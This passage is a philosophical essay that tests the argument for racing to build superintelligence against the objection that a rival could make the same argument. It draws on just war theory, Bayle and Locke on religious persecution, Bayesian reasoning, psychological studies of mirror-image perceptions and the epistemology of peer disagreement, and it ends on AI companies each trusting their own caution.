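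De Victoria used this idea to reject conquest as a reason for war. If a prince could justly fight to extend his empire, he wrote, his enemy might have an equally just cause, and both would be innocent. Killing innocent people is unlawful, so the war would be just but the killing in it unlawful, which is a contradiction. Panizza (2005), in *Political Theory and Jurisprudence in Gentili's De Iure Belli*, connects this passage with what some historians call the relativism of patriotism, the idea that if love of country entitles one state to seek an empire, it entitles every other state to do the same.

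This is a mirror objection, and a better one than critics of racing usually have. De Victoria could derive a contradiction because he held that a just war requires a guilty enemy, so if one side's war is just, the other side must be in the wrong. An advocate of racing doesn't have to say that China is guilty of anything, so she can accept that China should race too. The objection would work against her if she said that China does wrong by racing and her own country doesn't. She would then have to show a difference between the two countries, as de Victoria's prince has to show who did the original wrong.

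The Italian jurist Alberico Gentili disagreed with de Victoria later in the century. He thought a war could be just on both sides if each had a plausible claim, and he compared the enemies to the parties in a lawsuit. Someone who sues on reasonable grounds and loses hasn't acted unjustly by suing. Gentili admitted that pure justice can't be on both sides, but he thought that in most wars people can't see clearly enough to tell which side has it. Hugo Grotius, who sided with de Victoria, also drew a legal comparison, arguing that a war can no more be just on both sides than a legal claim can. Both comparisons seem right as far as they go, since two neighbours may each have good reason to think they own a field that belongs to only one of them.

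Gentili also allowed preventive wars, which bear more directly on racing. De Victoria had ruled them out by requiring that a wrong must already have happened. Gentili replied that nobody should have to wait for the first blow if it is safer to meet it halfway, and he quoted Cicero's view that everyone should have "the privilege of fearing what he chooses". He wanted the other European powers to unite against the Turks and the Spanish before either took up arms, because he believed both were planning to dominate the world.

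The racing argument is closer to this than to de Victoria's punishment of a past wrong, since its advocates fear what a rival might do after winning. But both sides can share such a fear as easily as they can share a sincere belief, so fear alone would justify both governments. Gentili narrowed the range of reasonable fears by telling his readers to oppose powerful and ambitious princes, but this doesn't distinguish the United States from China, because each can plausibly describe the other that way.

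According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, modern just war theory officially requires a state considering war to weigh the good and evil that the war would bring to everyone, including the enemy and third parties, but states often count only their own gains and losses. By this standard, a government that showed that racing was good for its own citizens would still have to weigh the effects on everyone else.

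But some recent philosophers argue that partiality belongs in the ethics of war, and that it can sometimes justify soldiers on both sides in fighting. Seth Lazar (2013), in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, starts from people's duties to protect their families, friends and comrades. When an enemy attacks, soldiers can sometimes carry out these duties only by killing. Many of the people they kill have done nothing to lose their right to life, but Lazar thinks the duty to protect can sometimes help justify overriding that right. Soldiers whose country started an unjust war may also have families under threat, so some of these soldiers may be justified in fighting on much the same grounds as their opponents.

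The philosopher Jeff McMahan objects that this doesn't explain how a duty to one's own people can override the duty not to intentionally kill someone who has kept the right to life. Lazar responds in *A Reply to McMahan* that many of the soldiers who die in ordinary wars have kept that right, so killing them can be justified only as a lesser evil. Anyone who rejects his approach but wants to avoid pacifism must therefore explain what makes it the lesser evil. Lazar thinks our ties to the people we are protecting can be part of the explanation.

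Compatriots are a harder case than families, because most of them are strangers to one another. Davis (2021), in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, argues that some relationships give us reasons to be partial only in certain contexts or about certain goods, and that shared nationality is one of them. Similarly, a teacher may spend her evenings helping her own pupils but may not mark their national exams more generously. Davis uses the idea to defend national partiality in war. An advocate of racing still has to settle whether defending compatriots against a possible future defeat is a context in which a government may favour them, and whether it may do so by risking everyone's lives.

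The two sides don't even need the same kind of justification. Suppose the bystander is about to divert the trolley, and the workman can save himself only by throwing a grenade that will kill her and leave the trolley heading for the five. Many people feel that he may throw it. If they are right, the bystander has an impartial justification for diverting the trolley, and the workman has a personal one for stopping her. The philosopher Helen Frowe disagrees, arguing that if morality requires the bystander to save the five, it can't also permit the workman to prevent it.

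The same dispute could arise over AI. In the worked example with values of 60 and 40, A's victory is better for the world. B's people might still be much worse off under A than under their own government, and on the more permissive view they could be justified in trying to prevent A's victory. An American who proved that her country's victory was better for humanity as a whole wouldn't have proved that China ought to give up, though on Frowe's view she would be much closer to proving it.

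### Right on the facts and right on the evidence

De Victoria's exception for ignorance is another way for both sides to be justified, and it works even on a shared scale. Philosophers now explain it with Derek Parfit's distinction between several senses of "wrong". The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* illustrates it with a man who steals a baby's candy for fun, not knowing that the candy is poisoned. It is good that he took the candy, given the facts, but he acted badly given what he believed.

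An act has a fact-relative justification if it is right given all the relevant facts, and an evidence-relative justification if it is right given what the available evidence supports. In one of McMahan's examples, a homeowner hears that a murderer has escaped from the local prison. The murderer's innocent twin, who knows nothing about the escape, then breaks down outside and rings her doorbell to ask to use a phone. If she aims her shotgun at him, she may have an evidence-relative justification, but she doesn't have a fact-relative one. The twin knows that he is harmless and has good reason to defend himself.

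De Victoria treated such cases similarly, though he gave the mistaken side less credit. If a prince fights an unjust war because of an error he could not have overcome, his good faith excuses him, but only his opponent's cause is just in itself. De Victoria also denied that a prince's belief in his cause was enough. Princes "nearly always think theirs is a just cause", he observed, so if belief were enough, very many wars would be just on both sides. Even Turks and Saracens could then justly fight Christians, he added, since they thought they were serving God. He required a prince to examine his reasons with great care, consult wise people who could speak freely, and listen to those who opposed the war. Neither the adviser in Beijing nor the one in Washington can meet this standard just by being sincere.

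The trade-off premise is about chances, which suggests that someone who argues for racing is claiming the evidence-relative kind of justification. A person who knew all the facts would know whether a catastrophe was coming and who would win, so they would not need to weigh a 20% risk against anything. The comparison premise, "A Chinese victory would be worse," is more ambiguous. It might be a claim about what would actually happen or a best estimate from the American government's evidence.

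If both advisers are making claims about what would happen, and they use a shared scale, they can't both be right. If each is giving an estimate based on the available evidence, both can be right as long as their evidence differs. Each government has inside knowledge of its own plans and safety precautions but not of its rival's. American evidence might therefore support the estimate that a Chinese victory would be worse, while Chinese evidence supports the opposite. A single body of evidence couldn't support both. If the two governments could see each other's files, at least one would have to change its estimate or find fault with what it had read.

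In the worked example, A should race against a racing B only if it values its own victory more than 13.9 points above B's. Suppose A's government knows that one victory is worth 60 and the other 40, but isn't sure which is which. If it is 70% confident that its own victory is the better one, it should value that victory at 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54 and B's at 46. The gap is only eight points, so A should hold back. To pass the threshold, A has to be about 85% confident. For B's argument to succeed too, B has to be just as confident that its own victory is the better one. Two governments with separate evidence could each reach 85%, but an outsider who had seen both sides' evidence could not give both victories an 85% chance of being the better one.

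An evidence-relative justification may be all that an adviser can offer a government, because a government can't act on facts it has no way of knowing. But such a justification doesn't support everything that advocates of racing tend to say. The adviser can't infer that Beijing is acting unreasonably, since Beijing may have different evidence. She also can't assure the Kenyan that the world will be better off if America wins, only that America has grounds for thinking so. And if her government could easily learn more, perhaps by asking Chinese officials how they would use a lead, she has to explain why it should race on the evidence it already has.

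De Victoria had a rule for princes who have investigated who has the right to a piece of land and are still in doubt. If one of them already holds the land lawfully, the other may not attack him for it. If nobody holds it, as when a ruler dies without a clear heir, and one claimant offers to divide the land or settle for part of the claim, the other has to accept, even if he is strong enough to take everything. Nobody yet holds the power that advocates of racing expect superintelligence to bring, so the second case is the closer comparison. A government that followed the rule would have to accept a fair offer to share that power even if it expected to win the race. An advocate could reply that a decisive advantage, unlike land, may be impossible to divide, and that a rival could pretend to share it. To defend the alternatives premise in this way, she would need to know what terms the rival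 would accept and whether anyone could check that it kept them.

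## The seventeenth-century dispute over who may use force for the true religion

The fullest earlier debate about an argument that both sides can make concerned religious persecution. In October 1685 Louis XIV of France revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had protected the country's Protestants since 1598. Soldiers lodged in Protestant homes had already forced many families to convert through looting, rape and beatings. Defenders of forced conversion cited a parable in Luke's Gospel, in which a man whose guests refuse to come to his feast tells his servant to go out and compel people to come in.

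Most French Catholics thought that having the truth entitled them to persecute. Kilcullen and Kukathas explain in *Bayle & Religious Conflict* that many Protestants accepted the same principle and disagreed only about who had the truth. John Calvin, who had defended the burning of Michael Servetus for heresy in Geneva in 1553, foresaw the objection that his argument would also justify Catholics in suppressing Protestants. He replied that Catholics had no such right because the Protestants were correct. An advocate of racing says much the same when she answers the objection that a rival could make her argument by insisting that her own country's victory really would be better.

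Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant philosopher living in Rotterdam, rejected the principle itself. The French authorities couldn't reach him, so they imprisoned his brother, who died in his cell in November 1685. Bayle's reply, *A Philosophical Commentary on These Words of the Gospel, Luke 14.23*, appeared the next year.

### An order that defeats its own purpose

Bayle assumes for the sake of argument that the persecutors have read the parable correctly. Solère (2016), in *The Coherence of Bayle's Theory of Toleration*, sets out what follows in five steps and calls it the reciprocity argument:

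1. Suppose God ordered the use of persecution to force conversions.
2. The purpose of the order is to protect and enlarge the true church.
3. But every church believes that it is the true one.
4. So every church will persecute every other, including the one that really is true.
5. So the order may destroy the true church, which is the opposite of its purpose.

God would have foreseen all this, including what Bayle calls "an Iliad of Miserys" for the true believers. A good and wise God would not have given such an order, so the persecutors must have misread the parable.

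Bayle assumes that one church is the true one and asks what would happen to it. He doesn't claim that all churches are equally true, or that nobody can tell which one is true. His argument differs from refutation by logical analogy because it depends on how people would behave once they had heard the order. If only the true church could hear it, the argument would fail at the fourth step. A critic of racing who followed Bayle could grant that one side's victory would be better, and ask what happens to that side once everyone believes that the better side should race.

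### The duty to follow a mistaken conscience

The persecutors replied that God gave the right to use force only to the true church, and that heretics who use force are usurping that right. Bayle was indignant at the idea that the same beating could be a virtue in one man and a crime in another, but the idea isn't absurd in itself. Only a real judge may send a thief to prison, not a man who merely believes he is one.

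Bayle's answer starts from a premise his opponents accepted, that it is always a sin to act against one's conscience. By conscience he means a person's own judgement that an act is right or wrong. A believer who judges an act to be wrong thinks that God forbids it, so if he does it anyway he knowingly disobeys God. He shows the same contempt for God's authority even if God doesn't actually forbid the act. Bayle gives the example of a landowner who orders his servants to kill the wolves on his estate. Some misremember the order and kill the foxes instead. A reasonable master would blame them less than servants who killed neither.

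Suppose that God has told all Christians to establish the truth by fire and sword, and consider a Socinian. (Socinians denied the Trinity, and both Catholics and Calvinists thought them heretics.) He can fight for his own doctrine, do nothing, or help his opponents. As he sees it, doing nothing and helping his opponents would both defy God, so the least sinful choice is to fight, even if the people he attacks belong to the true church. Someone might object that he could instead convert to the true religion. Bayle agrees that this would be best, but says that the Socinian can't choose it until he sees that the religion is true. Until then it seems false to him, and he would be wrong to embrace it.

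The persecutors could still blame the Socinian for being a heretic in the first place. Bayle replied that doctrines such as the Trinity are beyond human reason, so a person can inquire carefully and honestly and still get them wrong. If God had ordered persecution, he would have had no grounds to blame honest heretics for destroying his church.

The Socinian is in the same position as an official in Beijing who honestly but wrongly believes that a Chinese victory would be better for the world. A rule that only the better side may race won't hold the official back, because until he discovers his mistake, he will think the rule forbids the Americans to race, not the Chinese.

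Bayle's critics objected that if everyone must follow his conscience, then a fanatic who wrongly believes that God wants persecution must persecute, and Bayle seems to have justified him. Bayle granted that the fanatic must follow his conscience but denied that this made him innocent. On Solère's reading, an act is good only if the agent's conscience approves of it and it is not wrong in itself. Forcing people to betray their consciences is wrong in itself, so the fanatic sins by persecuting, though he would sin more by defying his conscience. He is to blame for having only sinful choices, because reason could have shown him that persecution is wrong, whereas reason can't settle the doctrine of the Trinity.

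Kilcullen and Kukathas think Bayle was more lenient, and that on his principles an honest mistake about morality can excuse too. But they add that he wanted society to keep even sincere persecutors from gaining the power to act on their beliefs, without punishing them for holding those beliefs.

An advocate of racing could borrow this last idea. She could say that she doesn't want to punish China's leaders for their beliefs, only to keep decisive power out of their hands. But the adviser in Beijing could say the same about Washington, so who should judge which government needs restraining? John Locke put much the same question to the clergyman Jonas Proast.

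### Locke and Proast

Locke published *A Letter concerning Toleration* in 1689, and Proast, an Anglican, attacked it the next year. Proast supported only moderate penalties, which he thought would make people outside the Church of England consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. Locke replied in *A Second Letter concerning Toleration* (1690) that by the same reasoning Denmark should punish people for not being Lutherans, Geneva for not being Calvinists, and Vienna for not being Catholics.

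Proast protested in 1691 that he had defended nothing of the kind, since he wanted rulers to use force only for the true religion. He still held this view in 1704, when he wrote in *A Second Letter to the Author of the Three Letters for Toleration* that no ruler has any right to force people into a false religion, "how much soever he may persuade himself that it is the true".

Locke's main answer, in *A Third Letter for Toleration* (1692), starts from the premise that people must be able to carry out their duties. A ruler with a duty to promote the true religion must therefore be able to identify it, either by knowledge or by belief. Locke uses "knowledge" strictly, for what is self-evident or can be demonstrated, and he says that nobody can demonstrate an event as remote as Christ's resurrection. So the ruler must rely on belief, and every ruler believes in his own religion. If Proast convinces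 rulers that they have this duty, and one of them is also convinced that his religion is the true one, Locke asks, "what shall stop his hand?" On this argument, Locke says, "king Louis of good right comes in with his dragoons", which would make the French persecution as legitimate as the English penalties.

Proast tried to close this gap by limiting the duty to rulers who believe in their religion on "just and sufficient grounds", which he said only the true religion offers. Locke, in *A Fourth Letter for Toleration*, which he left unfinished in 1704, asked who was to judge the grounds. He saw only two candidates, Proast and the ruler himself, and wrote, "A third competitor in this judgement I know not where you will find." If Proast judges, the rulers of the world will have to consult him. If each ruler judges his own grounds, the condition excludes nobody, because nobody believes something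 on grounds that he himself thinks insufficient.

Proast also argued that true believers can reach a "full assurance" that nobody can have of a false religion. Locke answered with the story of the Reynolds brothers, two learned men, one Anglican and one Catholic, who wrote to each other and succeeded in converting each other. Each then held his new religion so firmly that the other could never win him back. If full assurance pointed to the true religion, the brothers would have ended up in the same church. Locke also asked what Huayna Capac, the emperor of Peru, who had never heard of Christianity, should have done. He couldn't promote Christianity, so he could only neglect his supposed duty or use force for his own religion.

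According to Locke, Proast's position finally amounted to saying that "the magistrate that is in the right, is in the right", which was like telling a lost traveller that the way to find the road is to be on it.

Proast accused Locke in turn of encouraging doubt about whether any religion is true. *Toleration and Relativism* (1997), an essay on the exchange, describes his charge as the claim that toleration would decline into unbelief and moral relativism. But Locke said plainly that there was one true religion and that the Church of England taught it. When he compared the French king's trust in his clergy with anyone else's, he wrote "I do not say, he judges as right". He meant only that the king had as much right as others to follow his own judgement. A critic of racing can likewise think that an American victory would be better than a Chinese one and still object to telling governments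 that the better side should race.

Locke also noticed that the words "true religion" favored whoever claimed them. "The very intitling one's self to that, sets a Man on the right side," he wrote, and he challenged Proast to name any church other than the Church of England that he would allow to be true. Phrases such as "the free world" or "the responsible developer" can have the same effect in arguments about AI, unless the speaker says what would make a country or company lose the title.

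### A true principle and a rule that is safe to adopt

Locke and Proast disagreed partly because they were judging different things. Proast was defending a principle, which for racing would be "the better side may race", while Locke was attacking the instruction that people will in fact follow if they accept it, "race if you believe you are the better side".

The principle can be true even if it is dangerous to tell people to act on it. Nobody disputes that people who are sober enough to drive may drive. But if drivers applied this principle by judging their own sobriety, many drunk people would drive home. Their crashes wouldn't show that sober people may not drive, but they would give the legislature a good reason to set a limit that the police can measure, rather than leave the decision to drivers.

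So Proast is right that misuse doesn't make a principle false. Locke estimated that for every ruler with the true religion there were five hundred with false ones, and that a duty to use force would therefore do five hundred times more harm than good. Even if his count were exact, the one ruler with the true religion might still have the right Proast claimed for him.

Locke nevertheless concluded that God had never given rulers this power. He could do so because he and Proast both assumed that the supposed duty came from a law God had given to all rulers. A wise lawgiver doesn't make a law that does more harm than good when fallible people try to obey it. Bayle relies on the same assumption when he infers from the damage an order would do that God never gave it. Nobody claims that a lawgiver of this kind has told governments to race. Without such a lawgiver, the damage counts against adopting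 or proclaiming the principle but doesn't show that it is false. Rule consequentialists would disagree, because they think an act is right only if the rules with the best overall results would allow it.

The earlier example shows how much damage misuse could do. With A's victory worth 60 and B's worth 40 on a shared scale, the expected value was 52.2 if only A raced, 47.5 if neither did, and 40 if both did. If everyone applied the principle correctly, only A would race, and the result would be better than under a ban that both sides obeyed. But if each side believed it was the better one, both would race, and the result would be worse than under the ban.

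Suppose A always recognizes that it is the better side, and let q be the chance that B wrongly thinks that it is. Telling both sides to race if they believe they are better then has an expected value of

52.2 − 12.2q,

which is higher than 47.5 only if q is below about 39%. De Victoria's remark that princes nearly always think their cause just suggests that q is a good deal higher than that.

### How far the comparison with racing holds

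This calculation is right for someone choosing a rule for both sides, such as a diplomat drafting a treaty. It would also suit a regulator considering whether to let the most careful AI company skip a waiting period. If each company could decide for itself whether it was the most careful, several would probably skip the wait.

A government deciding whether to race is in a different position. Locke insisted that a duty under the law of nature must fall on all rulers equally, but an American decision to race isn't a law for China, and China isn't waiting for American permission. If B will race whatever A does, a ban that both sides obey isn't possible. On the same figures A should then race, even though "race if you believe you are the better side" is a bad rule to give to both. B will misapply that principle whether or not A acts on it. A should count some of the damage from B's racing against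 its own choice only if A's conduct or public arguments affect what B does.

A government can also decide in secret, which would avoid the disadvantage of proclaiming the principle. Bayle illustrates this disadvantage with a story set in China. Missionaries from the pope arrive there for the first time, and the emperor asks what they do with people who have heard their sermons a hundred times and still don't believe. They answer honestly that, once they are strong enough, they will imprison such people, beat them into church and hang a few as an example. Bayle says the emperor would be right to expel them within two hours, and that China would then never hear the Gospel. But he admits that such frank missionaries are imaginary. Real ones would keep the principle to themselves, and a government could likewise race hard while saying little about why.

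Many advocates of racing, including Aschenbrenner and the White House, have published their case for anyone to read. Bayle warned persecutors that their victims could adopt the arguments used against them. He imagines a church that is persecuted in one country but is the strongest in another. Its persecutors explain that God requires the true church to stamp out heresy, and the victims are persuaded. They can then reply "you have taught me one Lesson that I did not know before", and begin persecuting where they have the power. The better the persecutors' arguments, he says, "the smarter Rods they furnish their Adversarys to scourge themselves in another place".

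A Chinese official could learn from Aschenbrenner in the same way. He could accept that a short lead in superintelligence might be decisive but reject the claim that democracies should hold that lead. Publishing the case for racing may therefore spread the stakes premise to people who will never accept the comparison premise. The warning applies less to a government that already knows its rival accepts the stakes premise, because publishing the case would then teach the rival little.

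Bayle also had a reason for condemning persecution that doesn't apply to racing. He thought forcing anyone's conscience was wrong in itself, so even the true church had no right to do it. Most critics of racing object to building AI quickly because it is dangerous, not because they think it is wrong in itself, so an advocate can reply that the danger is worth accepting.

The greatest difference may be in the evidence. Proast claimed that the true religion has a "perpetual advantage" because its grounds look better the more closely people examine them. Locke replied that reasons a ruler has never heard of, or never weighed properly, can't guide what he does. The same is true of governments, but they are arguing about matters that people can investigate. A Kenyan or Brazilian scholar can find out which country's courts have ruled against its leaders and which country's voters have removed them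 from office. She could be the third judge that Locke couldn't find, at least on those points. She would have a harder time predicting how either government would behave once it had decisive power, and neither has agreed to accept her verdict.

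## How much confidence to keep when a rival reasons the same way

No judge accepted by both governments has settled which of them would use decisive power better, so each relies on its own judgment. A critic can restate the mirror objection as a doubt about that judgment. He grants that the American argument may be sound, but says Americans would probably believe it even if it weren't, in which case their belief is very little evidence for it.

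### What the verdict "we are better" is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this complaint precise. Take the odds of a claim before the evidence came in, and multiply them by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a government begins with even odds that its own victory would be better for the world than its rival's. Its officials study the question and conclude that it would. Suppose they had a 0.95 probability of reaching that verdict if it was true and a 0.90 probability if it was false. The new odds are

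1 × 0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06,

which is a probability of about 51%. The officials may feel certain, but someone who knew how they think would be almost as undecided as before. A smoke alarm that went off on 95% of nights with a fire and 90% of nights without one would be just as little use, even on a night when the house really was burning.

In the earlier worked example, racing against a rival that was also racing made sense for A only if A was at least about 85% confident that its own victory would be the better one. If A's officials started at even odds and had only their own verdict to go on, they could reach 85% only if the probability that they would call their side better when it wasn't were no more than about 0.17.

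The rival's conclusion is also evidence. Suppose both governments meet this higher standard and make their mistakes independently. Washington concludes that an American victory would be better and is entitled to 85% confidence in that conclusion. It then learns that Beijing, which is just as reliable, has concluded the opposite. One of them has made an unlikely mistake, but each was equally likely to make it, so Washington's confidence should return to 50%.

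### Opponents who explain each other the same way

The 0.90 figure is invented, but psychologists have found people on both sides of a conflict judging in their own favour. Urie Bronfenbrenner, an American social psychologist who spoke conversational Russian, visited the Soviet Union and reported in 1961 that "the Russian's distorted picture of us was curiously similar to our view of them". He called this a mirror image. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026) recounts that each side took the other's actions as hostile and sometimes missed shared interests. Bronfenbrenner's evidence came from conversations on his trip, so he couldn't say how common these views were.

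A story of his, reprinted in Residua's *Young Trees* (1983), shows how the distortion works. Some American schoolchildren wondered why the Russians had trees along a road. One child suggested that the trees kept people from seeing what was going on beyond the road, and another suggested that planting them made work for prisoners. When asked about the trees along American roads, the children said they gave shade and kept the dust down.

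Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, measured this habit in adults. They asked how much each side's part in a conflict came from love of its own people and how much came from hatred of the other side. Each American participant rated only one political party, their own or the other, while Israelis and Palestinians rated both sides. The table gives the average ratings, which can be compared within a row but not between rows.

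| Who answered | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 Democrats and Republicans | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| 497 Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| 1,266 Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

All three groups thought their own side acted more from love than from hatred, and the other side more from hatred than from love, though the Palestinians rated the two motives almost equally for their own side. In a supplementary analysis, Waytz and colleagues found no sign that the pattern differed between Democrats and Republicans. They use "bias" to mean a tendency to answer in a certain way, not an error, so the results don't show whether one side in each conflict was right about the other.

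The comparison premise depends heavily on motives. An American who says her country is racing to protect people, while China is racing to dominate them, is explaining the same behaviour in two ways, as the children did with the trees. This habit may affect the alternatives premise too. In a further sample of 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence to hatred rather than love were less willing to negotiate and to vote for a peace deal. These correlations were weak (−0.23 and −0.15, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship), and they don't show which came first.

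In the last study, of 331 Democrats and Republicans, Waytz and colleagues offered some participants money for judging the other party accurately. Those not offered money rated the other party's hatred at 5.27 and its love at 3.89. Those offered money rated love higher, at 4.70, and hatred at 4.35. The money may have made them think harder, or they may only have guessed which answer the experimenters would reward. Either way, people were able to give a less harsh view. Officials who advise on AI policy rarely lose anything by being too harsh about a rival.

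Surveys of Americans and Chinese show a similar, though less tidy, gap. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026), 78% of Americans think China wants a dominant role in the world. In a 2025 survey of Chinese adults, 41% said China *should* have a dominant role and 48% preferred shared leadership. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2016) found that 66% of Americans thought China was actively working to undermine American influence, while 58% of Chinese thought their country was trying to cooperate. The Americans could still be right about Beijing, since the Chinese public doesn't decide what its government will do with advanced AI.

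The two countries' views of each other also don't match exactly. In the 2016 survey, Chinese respondents rated their warmth toward the United States at 67 on a scale from 0 to 100, while Americans rated theirs toward China at 44. Ten years later, Abbe describes Chinese observers as more negative than American ones, and in China Pulse's *Threat and Opportunity* (2026), 73% of Chinese respondents saw the United States as a threat.

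Another pair of surveys allows a rough check on the Bayes example. Smeltz and Dong's *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* reports that 69% of Chinese and 53% of Americans believe their own country's unique character makes it the greatest in the world. At least one of these majorities is wrong. Suppose that one of the two countries is the greatest, and take equal numbers of adults from each. Of the people who believe this about their own country, 57% are right if it is China and 43% if it is the United States. Using the 2012 American figure of 70% instead, the share would be about half in either case. On this question, patriotic conviction is about as good a guide as chance, though "greatest" is much vaguer than "would do less harm with decisive power", and a public isn't a government.

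Leaders may do no better. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, surveyed US senators, used stand-ins for the Soviet leadership, and read both governments' declarations about nuclear arms. He concluded that the two sides had different views of what each stood to gain or lose by arming, and that neither view was accurate. The Soviet half of that finding is less secure because he used stand-ins. More recently, *The Damocles Delusion* combined experiments in the United States and China with a survey of Russian elites and the writings of American foreign policy elites during the Cold War. It found that people who feel their state is powerful perceive more threat, because they rely on gut feeling and prior beliefs. Both governments in an AI race could easily make that mistake at the same time.

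An American adviser's attempt to imagine how the world looks from Beijing can backfire. Abbe warns that taking an adversary's perspective can make people more suspicious when they already feel threatened, and that Americans tend to project their own point of view onto others. She instead recommends seeking information that would test one's assumptions.

### Whether to move towards an equal

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they have equally good evidence about it and are equally good at judging that evidence. What should peers do when they find that they disagree?

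In David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out in their heads what each diner owes on a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and her friend gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become about as confident in the other's answer as in their own. She can't dismiss his answer by arguing that he must have slipped because the right answer is $43, since that relies on the calculation in dispute. She needs an independent reason to doubt him, such as noticing that he has had a lot of wine.

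Adam Elga defends a similar view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), and adds an argument about track records. In his example, two equally good judges of horse races often disagree about which horse won. If one of them assumes each time that the other is probably wrong, after a hundred races she will conclude that she is the better judge, though she has never checked a single result. A government that blames every disagreement with its rival on the rival's bad judgement will likewise grow more contemptuous of the rival without gaining any new evidence.

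If the advisers in Washington and Beijing are peers, and each is 90% sure that their own country's victory would be better for the world, Elga and Christensen would say that both should lower their confidence to about 50%. On the figures in the worked example, neither country should then race if the other is racing.

But Elga doesn't think most political opponents are peers in the relevant sense. He imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many related questions, such as whether souls exist and what makes a life valuable. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about nearly all of these related questions, so she never considered Beth as likely as herself to be right about abortion. If Ann sets these questions aside too, she has hardly anything left on which to judge Beth. The American adviser could likewise keep her confidence by pointing out that her counterpart is wrong about Taiwan, press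 freedom and the detention of Uyghurs, but he can keep his by making a similar list of her errors. Christensen would be stricter about what each can count against the other, because disagreements so closely tied to the original one are hardly independent of it.

Thomas Kelly objects, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), that splitting the difference ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the advisers have the same files, which support an 80% probability that an American victory would be better. She reads them correctly and says 80%, while he misreads them and says 20%. If both must move to 50%, his error counts for as much as her good judgement. Kelly thinks a peer's opinion is only part of the evidence, so she should lower her estimate somewhat and he should raise his by much more. He also accepts that peers' opinions can outweigh the original evidence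 when enough of them reach the same view independently.

If both advisers follow Kelly, each will think he or she read the files correctly, so both will lower their confidence only a little. Locke made the same complaint against Proast, that everyone will take advice addressed to whoever is in the right. Kelly could reply that he is describing what it is reasonable to believe, not offering a procedure that people who have misjudged their evidence can follow safely. That seems a fair defence of his theory, but it is little help to a government deciding whether to gamble on its own reading.

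Jennifer Lackey takes a middle position in *A Justificationist View of Disagreement's Epistemic Significance* (2010), arguing that how far to move depends on how well justified one's belief was initially. In one of her examples, someone counting colleagues who will attend a conference says that two and two make four, and a normally sensible friend denies it. The person counting shouldn't drop to 50% confidence. She knows that she is sober and sincere but can't be as sure about him, so the most likely explanation is that something has gone wrong with him. In the restaurant bill case, where either friend could easily have made a mistake, each should move a good deal.

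In the case for racing, the comparison premise combines a claim about China's political system with a forecast, and they warrant different levels of confidence. The adviser in Washington has excellent reason to believe that China's leaders don't face elections they might lose, and she could hold to that even if her counterpart denied it. When she forecasts how either government would behave with more power than any government has ever had, she is closer to the diner doing long division, and she should move a good way towards the view of a rival who is as able and well informed as she is.

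### When a rival is not an equal

A Chinese official who makes the same argument may be less well informed than his rivals, because a government that censors the press and punishes dissent deprives its own advisers of facts and criticism. And if he would have to say his country was superior whatever he thought, his saying so is only weak evidence that it is.

A rival's contrary verdict should lower confidence only slightly if the rival would very probably have given it in any case. Suppose American officials, who face hostile newspapers and an opposition party, would wrongly call their own side better with probability 0.50, while Chinese officials would do so with probability 0.90. Both would correctly call their own side better with probability 0.95. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives a 66% probability that an American victory would be better after the American verdict alone, and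 64% after adding the Chinese one. An official in Beijing who accepted these figures would also arrive at 64% for the United States. That is well short of the 85% that racing required in the example, so discounting the rival's opinion doesn't by itself restore enough confidence.

The 0.50 also needs defending. A free press helps if officials read it and let it change their minds. Much of what an American adviser knows about Chinese AI is secret, so journalists can't easily correct it. Democrats and Republicans share one of the freest presses, yet Waytz and colleagues found that they judge each other's motives in opposite ways. Free institutions probably do give an advantage, but an adviser can't assume that it extends to every question, especially questions on which both of her country's parties agree.

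Censorship also makes it hard to learn what people in China think. Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, in *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership*, interviewed 1,002 adults by phone and warn that closed media and self-censorship call for some scepticism, although other surveys have found similar patterns. Self-censorship affects what people tell an interviewer, and closed media affect what they believe. When many people learned an opinion from the same broadcaster, their agreement is not independent evidence for it. The adviser would learn more from a Chinese scholar abroad, who has read the uncensored record and can speak freely. If she still thinks an American victory would be worse, the adviser can't attribute her view to censorship.

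### Companies that each trust themselves most

AI companies mostly can't dismiss a rival's judgment as a product of censorship. Their staff tend to have similar training and read the same research, and some move from one firm to another. If people at five companies each say that theirs is the most careful, at most one group is right, so such judgments are correct at most one time in five. An employee who knows only that her colleagues believe their company is the most careful has no reason to be more than 20% confident that it is.

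However, a company's comparison premise is true as long as the company is more careful than whichever rival would otherwise win, even if it isn't the most careful of all. If the most reckless of the five is also in the lead, the other four can all truthfully say that they are more careful than the company they hope to beat. The one-in-five limit therefore applies only to claims to be the most careful. To make the weaker claim, though, an employee needs to know who would win if her own company held back.

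Katja Grace, who had surveyed more than 550 AI researchers about the technology's effects, compared the AI race in TIME in 2023 to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. One person sees that sprinting might break the ice and drown them all, but thinks Bob might sprint anyway and reckons that "I can sprint more carefully than Bob". She may be right, but being more careful than Bob doesn't show that she is careful enough for the ice to hold. Grace also notes that researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune may care a great deal which company wins, when it matters little to most other people. This gives them a motive to think highly of their own caution.

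The risk that someone will sprint grows with the number of competitors. If each of five competitors has a 30% chance of overrating its own care enough to sprint, and they decide independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the decision tends to fall to whoever is most optimistic. A company that is more confident than equally informed competitors should therefore suspect that it is too optimistic.

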